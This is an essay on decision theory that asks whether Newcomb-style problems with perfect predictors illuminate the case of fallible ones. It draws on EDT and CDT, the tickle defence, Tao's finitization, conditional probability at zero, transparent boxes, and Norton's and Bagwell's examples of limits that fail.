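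This reply is called the tickle defence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defines a tickle as a reliable signal of the underlying state, and gives the example of an itch in the left little finger that the agent feels whenever the million is in the box. If A is the act, S the state and T the tickle, the defence works when

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

Once she knows about the tickle (T), learning what she will do (A) gives her no more information about the state (S). Statisticians say that T screens off S from A. In Mr. Psi's game, the player's religious belief has the same role as the tickle.

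Few people facing a skilled predictor would have such a feeling. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that a rational agent always has a substitute for it, which he called a metatickle. Whatever lets the predictor foresee her choice must influence that choice, and Eells thought it could influence a rational agent only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what she believes and wants, her choice therefore gives her no further information. Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, added that the relevant beliefs and desires are those she has at the end of deliberation.

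Critics have questioned nearly every step, objecting for instance that the agent may not know her own mind that well and that the argument does not explain how she comes to know it. Huttegger describes an attempt by the philosopher Brian Skyrms to fill this gap by treating deliberation as a feedback loop. As the agent becomes more inclined to one-box, she grows more confident that the million is there. This changes the values she assigns to the two acts, which in turn changes her inclination. Skyrms found that, on Eells's and Jeffrey's assumptions, this process does not reliably make EDT agree with CDT. Huttegger drops one of these assumptions and gets wider agreement, but the two theories can still conflict if the agent expects not to be fully effective in acting on her decisions.

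So even to find out what EDT recommends against an ordinary predictor, one may need a theory of self-knowledge and a model of how people deliberate. For a perfect predictor the answer takes a few lines. Let T be anything the agent might learn about herself that leaves both acts possible. Because the forecast always matches the choice,

P(full | one-boxing and T) = 1

P(full | two-boxing and T) = 0

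Screening off requires these two numbers to be equal, so no such T can do it. Only a tickle that reveals which act she will perform could do it. Someone who shares Jeffrey's view could reply that she has this information once she finishes deliberating. But by then she has nothing left to decide, and EDT can't compare the two options because it assigns no value to an act of probability zero.

The e/q bound shows how much of this holds for a nearly perfect predictor. Suppose he errs 1% of the time, half of all players have a certain tickle, and those players split evenly between the two acts. The one-boxers with the tickle make up a quarter of all players, so he is wrong about at most 4% of them, and the same goes for the two-boxers with the tickle. Most of the correlation between act and prediction then remains among players with the tickle. If only 2% of players have the tickle, he could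 be wrong about half of them, no better than a coin toss, and the correlation among them could disappear. The tickle defence can therefore work against a very accurate predictor only if the tickle is rare or nearly settles what the agent will do.

Perfection simplifies matters most for EDT. A CDT agent doesn't need to know the predictor's method, because her comparison of the options comes out the same at every accuracy. An FDT agent does need to know it, even when the predictor is perfect, because she asks whether the prediction depends on the output of her decision procedure. A prediction can correlate perfectly with her choice without depending on that output. If a gene fixed both her choice and the contents of the box, and nobody had modelled her reasoning, supposing a different output would not change the gene. So a writer who calls a predictor perfect and leads the reader to expect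 FDT to take one box is also assuming that the predictor models the agent. Accuracy alone doesn't imply this, though the assumption is natural because it is hard to imagine another method that would never fail.

### Error terms

Mathematicians take limits for a similar reason. The average slope of y = x² between x and x + h is 2x + h. As h goes to zero, the slope becomes 2x, which no longer depends on h. In Newcomb's problem, EDT's advantage for one-boxing is (a + b − 1)M − T, where a and b are the predictor's accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers. If both are 1, the expression simplifies to M − T, the difference between the two prizes.

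The mathematician Terence Tao discusses the general practice of working with limiting cases in *Soft analysis, hard analysis and the finite convergence principle* (2007). Hard analysis deals with finite quantities and explicit bounds, and soft analysis with infinite objects and qualitative properties, such as whether a sequence converges. In Tao's rough dictionary between the two, "vanishes" in soft analysis corresponds to "is small" in hard analysis, and a quantity at its local optimum corresponds to one with no nearby competitor that is significantly better. Tao thinks soft analysis is often a convenient abstraction of hard analysis, with notation that hides how the finite quantities depend on one another.

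His main example is the standard undergraduate theorem that every bounded monotone sequence of real numbers converges. Take a sequence that never decreases and never goes above 1. For any tolerance ε, however small, there is a point N after which no two terms ever differ by more than ε.

It is surprisingly hard to say the same thing about a finite sequence. The claim that a long enough sequence settles down at some point is trivially true, because we can pick the last term and nothing comes after it. The claim becomes false if we require the settling point N to depend only on ε and not on the length of the sequence. A sequence can stay at 0 until its final term and then jump to 1, and a longer sequence can delay that jump past any given N.

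In the version that works, we first choose a tolerance ε and a function F that sets how long a stretch of stability we want, depending on where the stretch starts. Then every sufficiently long non-decreasing sequence between 0 and 1 contains a position N such that the terms from N to N + F(N) all lie within ε of one another. The required length depends on ε and F, but not on the sequence.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and we want a stretch, starting at some position N, over which the sequence rises by no more than 0.1 in the next N + 1 steps. If we number the terms from 0, the stretches to check run from 0 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 7, 7 to 15 and so on, and ten of them take us to term 1,023. If the sequence rose by more than 0.1 over each stretch, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which is impossible, so at least one stretch is stable. *Rates of metastability for iterations on the unit interval* (Sipoș,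 2020) gives the general bound, which comes from repeating the step from N to N + F(N) roughly 1/ε times, where F(N) is the required length of a stretch starting at N. The bound is manageable when the required stretches are short, but it grows very fast as they get longer. If F(N) is 2 to the power N, the first four stretches end at 1, 3, 11 and 2,059, and the fifth ends at a number with 620 digits.

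The infinite theorem takes only one line to state, compared with a paragraph for its finite counterpart, yet Tao proves each from the other. Powell (2019) explains in *A note on the finitization of Abelian and Tauberian theorems* that the equivalence between convergence and this finite kind of stability follows from logic alone. Proving the short statement therefore in a sense proves the long one too, which is about as much as anyone could hope for from a limiting case.

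Even so, you can't tell from the short statement when a sequence will settle. Sipoș points out that monotone sequences can converge arbitrarily slowly, so no single rate covers all of them. It is also risky to guess the finite version from the infinite one. Tao tried this with the infinite pigeonhole principle, that if the whole numbers are sorted into finitely many colours, at least one colour contains infinitely many of them. Gaspar and Kohlenbach (2010), in *On Tao's "finitary" infinite pigeonhole principle*, describe a counterexample to his first finite version, which he then repaired by strengthening its premise.

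For decision theory, the analogy supports only the claim that a case without error terms is easier to state and calculate with, and that in favourable circumstances nothing is lost by removing them. Tao's example is very favourable because the finite statement is exact and has been proved equivalent to the infinite one. Nobody has such a theorem connecting the right choice against a perfect predictor with the right choice against fallible ones, and theorists don't even agree on what the right choice is.

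Tao warns that a single concept in soft analysis can correspond to several in hard analysis, and this is true of perfect prediction. A predictor who is right 99% of the time might have a 1% chance of error with every player. He might instead be always right about 99% of players and always wrong about the rest, or rely on one interview question that happens to work well. As the error rate falls to zero, all three become the same perfect predictor. The limiting case is simpler because it merges them, so someone who has solved it still doesn't know how to treat each one.

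### Chess with unlimited computing power

Another argument for starting with idealised problems comes from computer science. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have defended what they call unbounded analysis, with chess as their standard example. This means asking how a program could solve a problem with unlimited computing power.

In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, had a person hidden inside. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how a machine could play perfectly if it were fast enough. It would label every possible final position as a win, draw or loss for White, then work backwards. A position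 where it is White's turn gets the best label White can reach in one move, and a position where it is Black's turn gets the worst label for White that Black can reach. The search is finite because the rules end games that go on too long without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too large for any real computer.

Shannon then suggested a practical substitute, which was to look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions by counting pieces. It took another 47 years, and several new ideas, before the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Knowing how to solve chess with unlimited computing power was not enough. Defenders of unbounded analysis argue that it was still necessary, because a researcher who can't describe a chess program even for an infinitely fast computer doesn't yet understand what the program has to compute, and faster hardware won't help.

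They also describe ways the method can fail. In one example, a program must decide whether to build a successor. If the program can simulate the successor exactly, it can check what the successor would do, but this works only for successors weaker than the original, because a program must be larger than any program it simulates in full. Assuming exact simulation removes the difficult part of the problem, which was how to trust a system whose actions one can't predict in detail. They suggest that a paper that was too easy to write is a warning sign.

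Unlimited computing power doesn't settle Newcomb's problem either. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has specified an idealised agent, AIXI, that considers every computable program that could be generating its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. LessWrong users who accepted this specification still disagreed about how the agent should represent the link between its choice and the forecast, and about how many boxes it would take. Some argued that in the shortest programs that fit its evidence, the opaque box would already be full or empty, so AIXI would take both boxes. Others argued that enough evidence about the predictor would favour programs in which the box's contents match the choice, so AIXI would take only one.

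### Does the argument work for prediction?

The chess argument moves from "no solution to the ideal problem" to "no solution to the realistic one". This is valid if every solution to the realistic problem also solves the ideal one. For computing power, it does. A program that beats Kasparov on a real computer would also beat him on an infinitely fast one, where it could leave the extra power unused. (The standard of success has to stay the same. Deep Blue did not play perfectly, so it would not count as a solution to the harder problem of perfect play.)

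A predictor's accuracy is different because it is part of the problem the agent faces, and she can't leave some of it unused. A theory might work for every fallible predictor but fail for a perfect one. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, EDT can compare paying with refusing if the driver could be wrong, but it leaves the value of refusing undefined if the driver can't be.

The argument does succeed for someone who, like Yudkowsky, wants a theory that covers every degree of predictive accuracy, including perfection. If such a theory fails for a perfect predictor, it isn't completely general. Mitchell Porter, who objected to extremes that don't happen, doesn't need a theory that general, and the comparison with chess gives him no reason to change his mind.

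A rule that works in a limiting case also may not work in other cases. Suppose a rule tells the agent to assume the forecast will match her choice and then pick the act with the larger prize. With a perfect predictor, this rule makes the same comparison as EDT, $1,000,000 against $1,000, and recommends one-boxing. Suppose instead that box A holds $1,000, box B holds either $2,000 or nothing, and the predictor is right 60% of the time. The rule compares $2,000 with $1,000 and still recommends one-boxing, but EDT values one-boxing at $1,200 and two-boxing at $1,800. The rule recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is only guessing, in which case EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing.

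The rule clearly needs to take the chance of error into account, but it is harder to say which chance. Shannon's algorithm defined the true value of every position, so his successors knew what they were trying to approximate. The solution to the perfect case provides no such target, because every way of estimating a perfect predictor's accuracy gives the same number. In Mr. Psi's game, an evidential agent who estimates Mr. Psi's accuracy from his overall record takes one box, while one who also considers her own answer in the interview takes both.

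## Why might limiting cases be harder?

A perfect predictor rules out two of the four cells in Newcomb's payoff table, which makes the arithmetic short. But the agent needs those cells to work out how she would have done if she had chosen differently.

CDT's recommendations can depend on outcomes that have probability zero. It recommends two-boxing partly because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, although nobody who plays against a perfect predictor ever wins the larger sum. Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT relies on impossible interventions. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), defends CDT with a simpler case. An agent must take one of two boxes, and she is certain that a predictor has correctly forecast which one. He put $100 in each box if he forecast that she would take the left one, and $10 in each if he forecast the right. EDT values the left box at $100 and the right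 at $10. CDT is indifferent, because both boxes contain the same amount. This verdict depends on what she would get by taking the right box when both contain $100, a combination that has probability zero.

Gallow thinks CDT is correct to consider this. An evidential agent would pay up to $90 for the left box, and a friend who could see $100 in both boxes would think she was wasting her money. An evidentialist can reply that someone who pays $50 for the left box ends up with $50, while someone who takes the right box for free ends up with $10. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, EDT values the boxes at $99.10 and $10.90, and both sides can make the same arguments. The error rate makes the missing cells possible, but doesn't settle whether an agent should consider them.

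### Dividing by zero

EDT has trouble with acts that the agent is certain she won't perform. The usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

If P(a) is zero, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) counts this as an important argument for CDT that he had left out of his earlier defence of EDT.

Jessica Taylor's *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes a program in a deterministic world that knows its own source code and has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If its model of the world implies that it will certainly take the $5, EDT's formula leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined. If the program then assigns that option a low value, it takes the $5, and its model turns out to be correct. A CDT program takes the $10. But to evaluate taking the $5 instead, it has to suppose that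 a physical law is broken, and Taylor points out that this violation might have effects of its own.

The bad outcome disappears if the model gives any positive probability ε, however small, to taking the $10. The probability of taking it and being $10 richer is then also ε, so the ratio of the two is 1. Taylor builds a version of EDT on this fact. Her programs can use an idealised device, called a conditional oracle, to check whether a conditional probability is above or below a given number. She accepts only patterns of answers that are limits of patterns in which every possibility has positive probability. A fixed-point theorem shows that at least one such pattern exists, and her program always takes the $10. She compares the method to a solution concept in game theory that allows for a vanishingly small chance that a player chooses an action by mistake. According to a later note on the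 post, the method sometimes fails when one program can pass the decision to another.

For picking up banknotes, it doesn't matter why the program departs from its usual choice. Against a predictor it does. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take both boxes, but has a tiny probability ε of taking one. Let c be the chance that the predictor foresees such a departure when it happens, and suppose he is always right when she takes both. His overall accuracy is 1 − ε(1 − c), which approaches 1 as ε shrinks, whatever c is. With M for the million and T for the $1,000, EDT's values don't contain ε at all:

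V(one box) = cM

V(both boxes) = T

At the usual stakes, one-boxing is better if c is above 0.001. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 if the departure is a change of mind that the predictor would foresee (c = 1), and nothing if it is a slip of the hand that nobody could foresee (c = 0). So a tiny chance of departing from the plan lets EDT calculate a value for one-boxing, but that value depends on the kind of departure, which "the predictor is perfect" doesn't specify.

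*Musings on Exploration* describes a case in which exploration itself causes the damage. An agent explores when it occasionally tries, at random, an act it would not otherwise choose, so as to learn what happens. A troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent's exploration step is active. Staying put is worth 0.5, crossing safely is worth 1, and crossing as the bridge explodes is worth 0. An agent that normally stays put crosses only when it explores, so the bridge explodes every time it crosses, and it values crossing at 0 however rarely it explores. An agent that normally crosses values crossing at nearly 1. According to the post, the example is not a good argument against this way of applying EDT, because somebody could probably devise a similar trap for almost any agent. The example does show that an agent's value for an act can be well defined even if it reflects only the times the agent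 took that act at random.

### News from the future

People seldom know their own source code, but they could in principle become certain of a choice by hearing about it in advance. Gallow calls knowledge of the future "foreknowledge" if the future events themselves cause it. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle with access to the future tells her that she will take the $1. If she is completely certain of this, EDT can't assign a value to taking the $100.

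Gallow says the agent should obviously take the $100. He compares her to a man who has an important meeting but knows he will stay in bed. The man tells himself there is no reason to get up, because he will miss the meeting anyway. But he knows this only because he knows he will stay in bed, and if he got up, he would no longer know it. Someone can know what they will choose without that choice being inevitable. When the agent finds herself reaching for the $100, she should start to think that the oracle was wrong or that she misheard.

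She can do this only if she left some room for error. In this example, a small chance of error removes the difficulty. If she gives the oracle a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, then conditional on her taking the $100, the oracle *was* wrong, and EDT compares $100 with $1 in the ordinary way. An agent who gave error zero probability could not reach this conclusion by updating on evidence. She would have to give up her earlier certainty some other way.

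The philosopher Reuben Stern has proposed a different rule, which Gallow rejects. Under Stern's rule, the agent holds her foreknowledge fixed while she considers each act. If the oracle has told her she will take the $100, she can consider taking the $1 only by working out what would happen if she took only the $1 and also took only the $100, and it isn't clear what that could mean.

Other puzzles about foreknowledge don't depend on certainty. Suppose an agent can take a bet on a fair coin that wins her $100 on heads and costs her $50 on tails, and the oracle says the coin will land tails. A causal theorist who uses the coin's chances to work out what would happen values the bet at 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50, or $25, even after hearing the oracle. Gallow agrees that this would be terrible advice, but he blames the way the theorist has imagined the bet. Betting doesn't affect the coin, so the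 theorist should hold the result fixed, along with everything else the agent's choice doesn't affect, and the bet is then worth −$50. If the oracle is right only 99% of the time, the theorist makes the same mistake, and the same correction gives −$48.50.

The same goes for a well-known problem for CDT. Death has predicted whether an agent will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the predicted city. The more she inclines towards Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and the reverse. Gallow makes Death's predictions perfect only to simplify the algebra. If surviving is worth 1 and dying 0, and Death is right with probability p about either choice, then under CDT

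V(Aleppo) − V(Damascus) = (2p − 1) × (P(she goes to Damascus) − P(she goes to Aleppo))

Whenever p is above 0.5, CDT favours the city she thinks she is less likely to visit. Perfection only makes the preference stronger.

### A million in plain view

When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect, an agent who sees the million can infer that she will take only that box. It is then hard to say what she is deciding. In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2019) seeks a philosophical foundation for reasoning about acts an agent will not perform. In *Reference Post*, Leong calls a decision problem trivial if the agent has only one option. On the post's "Triviality Perspective", she should take one box because she can't do anything else. This is correct, but we learn very little about decision theory from it.

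The alternative is the Counterfactual Perspective, which treats the question of what she should do as a question about a set of imagined worlds, one for each act. The problem is trivial until somebody explains how to construct these worlds. The interventions in CDT and FDT are two ways to do this. A third, which Leong calls erasure, drops one of the problem's assumptions so that more than one act is consistent with the rest.

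Leong thinks we can use both perspectives if we don't mix them. Suppose a student reasons that it has been settled since the beginning of time whether he will pass his exam, so he may as well go to the beach. He is mixing the perspectives by treating his result as fixed but his studying as open. If he considers only what will actually happen, whether he studies is settled too, and if he considers alternatives, his result can vary with them.

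In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, as in Parfit's hitchhiker, a 1% error rate makes both acts possible again, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes. But we can't tell from the error rate whether the agent should evaluate a single act given what she sees or a general way of responding to whatever she might see.

Leong has also proposed describing the problem in a way that avoids the impossible situation, by asking how an agent responds to an input, such as the sight of a full box or a simulation of it. A perfect predictor would never show a full box to somebody who would take both boxes, so we can't coherently ask what she does in front of one. But a program has an output for every input it accepts, including inputs it never receives, and the predictor needs only that output.

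The agent may see box B full or empty, and in either case she can take one box or both, so there are four policies for responding to what she sees. The third column of the table assumes that the predictor fills box B if she would take one box on seeing it full. The fourth column assumes instead that box B must be full if she will in fact take one box and empty if she will in fact take both.

| Response to a full box | Response to an empty box | Result if the predictor uses her response to a full box | Contents that make a forecast of her actual choice correct |
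|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | Full, she gets $1,000,000 | Full |
| One box | Both | Full, she gets $1,000,000 | Full or empty |
| Both | One box | Empty, she gets $0 | None |
| Both | Both | Empty, she gets $1,000 | Empty |

Every entry in the third column is a definite amount of money, and nothing impossible happens in any row. A small error rate changes the expected amounts only slightly. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about how people would respond to a full box, someone who always takes one box expects $990,000 and someone who always takes both expects $11,000, as in the version with an opaque box.

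This repair works well for anyone who wants to compare ways of responding, but it will not persuade somebody who is looking at the million and wants to know what to do now. Schwarz objects that, under FDT, the money this person can see is irrelevant, and all that matters is what the box would contain if FDT recommended something else. Critics make the same objection more forcefully with a case in which the visible box contains a bomb.

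### A forecast shown to a contrarian

The fourth column of the table shows that the predictor always being right may not determine whether the agent finds the box full or empty. If she would take only that box when she sees it full and both boxes when she sees it empty, either forecast would come true. *[LINK] Counterfactual Strategies* notes that, unless she commits to taking a visibly empty box alone, Omega can leave her with less money and still be consistent. If she would instead take both boxes when she sees it full and only that box when she sees it empty, either forecast would be wrong.

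*Decision Theory is multifaceted* reduces this last problem to its essentials. A predictor analyses somebody who must choose M or N, writes the predicted letter on a piece of paper and hands it to her. She reads it and chooses the other letter. Let f(x) be her choice after reading x. Then

f(M) = N and f(N) = M

A correct forecast would be a letter x for which f(x) = x, called a fixed point of f, and f has no fixed point. A more powerful predictor would do no better, because the obstacle is the rule that he must show her the forecast.

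In a comment on the post, Leong replied that the predictor can still know everything about her, including that she will choose N if he writes M, M if he writes N, and M if he writes nothing. He just can't write down a correct forecast. A comment on *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* explains why transparent boxes need not lead to this contradiction. If Omega bases his decision only on how she would respond to a full box, he can leave the box empty for a contrarian, even though she then takes one box.

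Predicting a probability instead of a definite choice helps in some cases. Suppose the paper gives a probability p that she will choose M, and let f(p) now be the actual probability that she chooses M after reading it. If f is continuous, meaning that small changes in p have small effects on her, some value of p is always correct. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal line f(p) = p and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. For instance, if she chooses M with probability 1 − p, the predictor can truthfully write 0.5. But the post describes a reader who chooses M whenever the paper expresses any doubt. If she also chooses N when p = 1, f drops from 1 to 0 there and never meets the line, so no value of p is correct.

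If this reader sometimes mistook 0.9999 for 1, the drop would become a steep slope and a correct probability would exist. But allowing the predictor some errors wouldn't fix the problem. Suppose that 99% of the time, a contrarian does the opposite of what she reads. A one-letter forecast shown to her is then right 1% of the time, whichever letter it shows. So a story about a predictor who shows people their forecasts and is right 99% of the time about each of them assumes that none of them is a contrarian.

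*Decision Theory is multifaceted* asks whether the ordinary Newcomb problem has the same flaw. As the agent deliberates, she gets evidence about what she will choose and therefore about the forecast, which seems a little like glimpsing the paper. An important difference is that the forecast affects what she reads on the paper, but if box B is opaque, her thoughts are the same whatever the predictor has put in it. She therefore makes the same choice under either forecast, and one of the two forecasts is correct.

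### Copies in different rooms

Exact copies are sure to make the same choice only if their inputs match in every respect that affects it, which is easy to forget. Suppose two copies of a program are in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and each reads its room number. If the program cooperates in odd-numbered rooms and defects in even-numbered ones, the copies will choose differently although their code is identical. Two people in different rooms would hardly ever have inputs that match this closely. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* uses a looser condition, on which two processes are equivalent if they behave in the same way once we relabel their inputs and outputs.

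Identical inputs can also be a handicap. Suppose two deterministic copies each win $100 if they choose different doors. With the same inputs, they always choose the same door and win nothing. If they could instead randomize independently, each taking the left door with probability x, they would choose different doors with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most one half. If each copy sees a different room number, they can win every time.

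Exact copies can also choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma if they randomise independently. If each cooperates with probability x, they choose alike with probability x² + (1 − x)², which is 0.98 when x is 0.99 but only 0.5 when x is 0.5. They could make sure they choose alike by using the same random numbers.

Even a small chance of error can change what EDT recommends to an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against her copy. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and she knows that they both plan to cooperate and that each has an independent 1% chance of slipping and defecting. If she defects, her copy still cooperates with probability 0.99. EDT then values cooperation at 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 and defection at 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96, so it recommends defection. Their choices match 98% of the time, far above EDT's 71% threshold for cooperating, but that threshold assumes that the choices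 are equally likely to match whichever way she chooses. As the chance of a slip goes to zero, the values of cooperation and defection approach 3 and 5. For exact copies that never slip, the values are 3 and 1, so EDT recommends cooperation.

This has the same cause as the unforeseen slip in Newcomb's problem. The random slip gives defection a positive probability, so EDT can evaluate it, but it also removes the connection between the copies, which had made defection unattractive. If the agent didn't yet know whether she and her copy were inclined to cooperate or defect, and thought the two plans equally likely, her choice would be evidence about which plan they shared. The 98% figure would then apply, and EDT would recommend cooperation.

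*Predictable Exploration* describes a related difficulty with learning agents. If other players can foresee an agent's experiments, the agent can learn in Newcomb-like problems that predictably taking a certain action leads to better outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, predictable cooperation leaves the agent open to exploitation, so it would probably learn to defect. The post suggests experimenting with whole policies instead of single acts, such as a policy of cooperating slightly more often than the agent expects the other player to.

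### Could she have chosen otherwise?

Taylor's limits, Leong's inputs and a shared source of random numbers are technical repairs that each specify something the original problem left vague, which makes calculation possible. They don't explain what it means for an agent who will certainly take one box to have been able to take both.

A bet described by the philosopher Arif Ahmed raises this question without any predictor. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or keep it down, with these payoffs:

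| | The past and the laws require her to keep it down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep arm down | $1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, nothing required her to keep it down, and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, she wins $1. But CDT, as usually formulated, recommends raising it, because she has no influence over the past or the laws and raising it pays $9 more in each column. As in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the $9 comparison relies on cells with probability zero.

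In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should keep her arm down. He argues that an agent should evaluate an act by assuming it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't affect. This means she should follow EDT if she thinks those facts determine her act, CDT if she thinks they don't, and a weighted average of the two if she is unsure.

Suppose the weights are simply her probabilities, and let d be her probability that facts outside her influence determine her act. If the predictor's accuracy p is the same in both cases, one-boxing is better in the standard Newcomb problem when

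d > T / ((2p − 1)M)

For her to take one box, d, her credence that the past determines her choice, must be above about 0.1% if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and above 0.5% if the predictor is right 60% of the time. A slight suspicion is therefore enough even with a mediocre predictor. On Kment's view, her decision depends on whether the past settles her choice, and it could do so even if nobody were any good at predicting it.

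Schwarz has the opposite intuition about the bet. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he finds another of Ahmed's cases more troubling. An agent has strong evidence that a deterministic principle is a law of nature. She wants to tell the truth and must either assert the principle or deny it. Suppose she asserts it and it is true. If she had denied it instead, with the past unchanged, something would have had to violate the principle, so her denial would also have been true. CDT, interpreted this way, therefore rates denial at least as highly as assertion. Schwarz thinks she plainly should assert the principle, and he suggests using impossible worlds to get that result.

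FDT needs impossible suppositions too. Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* that FDT has the agent consider different outputs of her algorithm, so she doesn't have to imagine that a copy or a perfect predictor fails to match her. But she must still imagine that a false mathematical statement is true. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities on such a supposition.

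One modest answer is that an act is possible for an agent if she can't yet rule it out. A comment on *Decision theory and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes* similarly points out that what counts as impossible depends on what she knows when she decides. This works for most choices but doesn't help an agent who already knows what she will do. Another approach is to stop asking what people mean by "could" and build agents that compute something definite instead. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong post on Pearl's methods, treats this as the easier task, although at least three alternatives remain, according to its full title.

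Making the predictor fallible makes these questions easier to overlook but doesn't answer them. If the agent's brain is deterministic, she will do only one thing, however accurate the predictor is. At 60% accuracy, the formulas give a number even for the act she won't do, so people can use them without asking what that number describes.

A defender of limiting cases can therefore reply that the confusion is useful. A problem with a 99% accurate predictor usually doesn't specify whether the predictor would foresee a last-minute change of mind, or whether he is forecasting an act or a response to what the agent sees. Readers seldom notice, because they can do the calculation without knowing. When the predictor is perfect, the calculation may have no answer or two answers, so the author has to specify these details. This is a good defence of the slip of the hand and the transparent boxes. It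 is weaker for the contrarian, because that case shows only that a certain story contradicts itself, and no decision theory needs to give advice about a story that can't happen.

Mitchell Porter could also object that we can learn some of this from ordinary cases. Mr. Psi was far from a perfect predictor, but his files still showed why a predictor's method matters.

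## When does a result at the limit hold close to it?

EDT recommends the same choice in Newcomb's problem whether the predictor is perfect or nearly perfect, but its recommendation in Parfit's hitchhiker changes when the predictor becomes perfect. So after solving a limiting case, we still need a way to tell whether the answer holds in nearby cases.

Physicists have the same problem when they reason about frictionless surfaces and infinitely large crystals. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes approximations from idealisations. An approximation is an inexact description of the system we care about. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the one we care about.

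Suppose a ball falls from rest through thin air. Its speed after t seconds is gt minus small corrections for air resistance, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Without the corrections, gt approximates the ball's speed. A second ball falling in a vacuum, which is an idealisation of the first, would have exactly this speed. Here it makes no difference whether we use the approximation or the idealisation. But Norton warns that we can't always find a second system that the formula describes exactly. A series of systems may get closer and closer to some value even though no system at the end of the series has it.

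### Stretching a sphere

Norton's examples use the ratio of a solid's surface area to its volume. Cut a sphere of radius 1 in half and join the halves with a cylinder of length a, which makes a capsule. Its ratio is

(2πa + 4π) / (πa + 4π/3)

This is about 2.12 when a is 10 and 2.01 when a is 100, and it approaches 2. If the capsule were infinitely long, it would be an infinite cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is also 2. (Norton defines the ratio for an infinite cylinder by cutting off finite lengths and letting them grow.)

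Now take the same sphere and stretch it evenly in one direction, so that it becomes an ellipsoid whose tips are a distance a from the centre. Its volume is 4πa/3, and its surface area gets closer and closer to π²a. The ratio therefore approaches

π²a / (4πa/3) = 3π/4

or about 2.356. The ellipsoid is already very close to this when a is 10, with a ratio of 2.367. Its surface satisfies the equation

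x²/a² + y² + z² = 1

As a goes to infinity, the first term disappears and leaves y² + z² = 1, which is the infinite cylinder again. The ratios approach 3π/4, but the shape at the limit has a ratio of 2.

The difference comes from the ends. A capsule's caps stay the same size as it grows, so they make up a smaller and smaller share of the whole. An ellipsoid tapers along its entire length. Halfway from the centre to the tip, its radius is 0.87 however long it is, and thinner parts have more surface for their volume. Stretching the ellipsoid moves the taper further from the centre but doesn't reduce its effect on the total, even though the infinite cylinder has no taper at all.

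| Growing shape | Ratio approached | Shape at the limit | Ratio of that shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
| Ellipsoid | 3π/4 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
| Sphere | 0 | None | None |

The last row is a sphere that grows equally in all directions. Its ratio is 3/r, where r is the radius, so the ratio approaches 0 as the sphere grows. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of 0, because a sphere is made up of points at the same distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from another.

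Norton thinks this matters in practice. Any finite chain of weights joined by springs conserves energy, but he shows that an infinite chain can start moving with nothing to set it off. A physicist studying a very long chain should therefore ask what happens as chains get longer, and be wary of asking what an infinite chain would do. Similarly, a decision theorist can ask what a theory recommends as the predictor's error rate shrinks, and separately what it recommends when the error rate is zero.

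### Commitment and a noisy signal

In the 1990s, game theorists found a gap like the ellipsoid's. Economists had held since Heinrich von Stackelberg's work in 1934 that a firm can gain by being the first to commit to a large output, because its rival then has to adapt. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in the rival's observation of the first move eliminates this advantage.

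Turocy (2016) works through Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. A leader and a follower each choose S or C, named after the economists Stackelberg and Cournot. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower does best by matching the leader. The leader gets 1 more from C than from S whatever the follower does, so if they move at the same time, the leader plays C, the follower matches it, and they get 4 each. If the follower instead sees the leader's move before choosing, S gets the leader 5 and C gets him 4, so he plays S and gains 1 from being able to commit himself.

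Suppose instead that the follower sees a signal that is wrong with probability ε. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only his own, and it is pure if nobody randomises. If the leader played S in a pure equilibrium, the follower would be sure of S, so he would dismiss any signal of C as a mistake and play S whatever he saw. The leader would then do better by switching to C and collecting 6, so no such equilibrium exists. If the leader plays C, the follower ignores the signal and plays C too, and neither would gain by changing. The only pure equilibrium therefore gives the leader 4.

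This argument doesn't depend on the size of ε. The leader gets 5 if the signal is perfect and 4 if it fails once in a trillion trillion times. The argument works because the follower starts out certain of the leader's move, and a noisy signal can't shift a probability of zero. With a perfect signal, a follower who sees C knows that the leader played C, whatever he expected beforehand.
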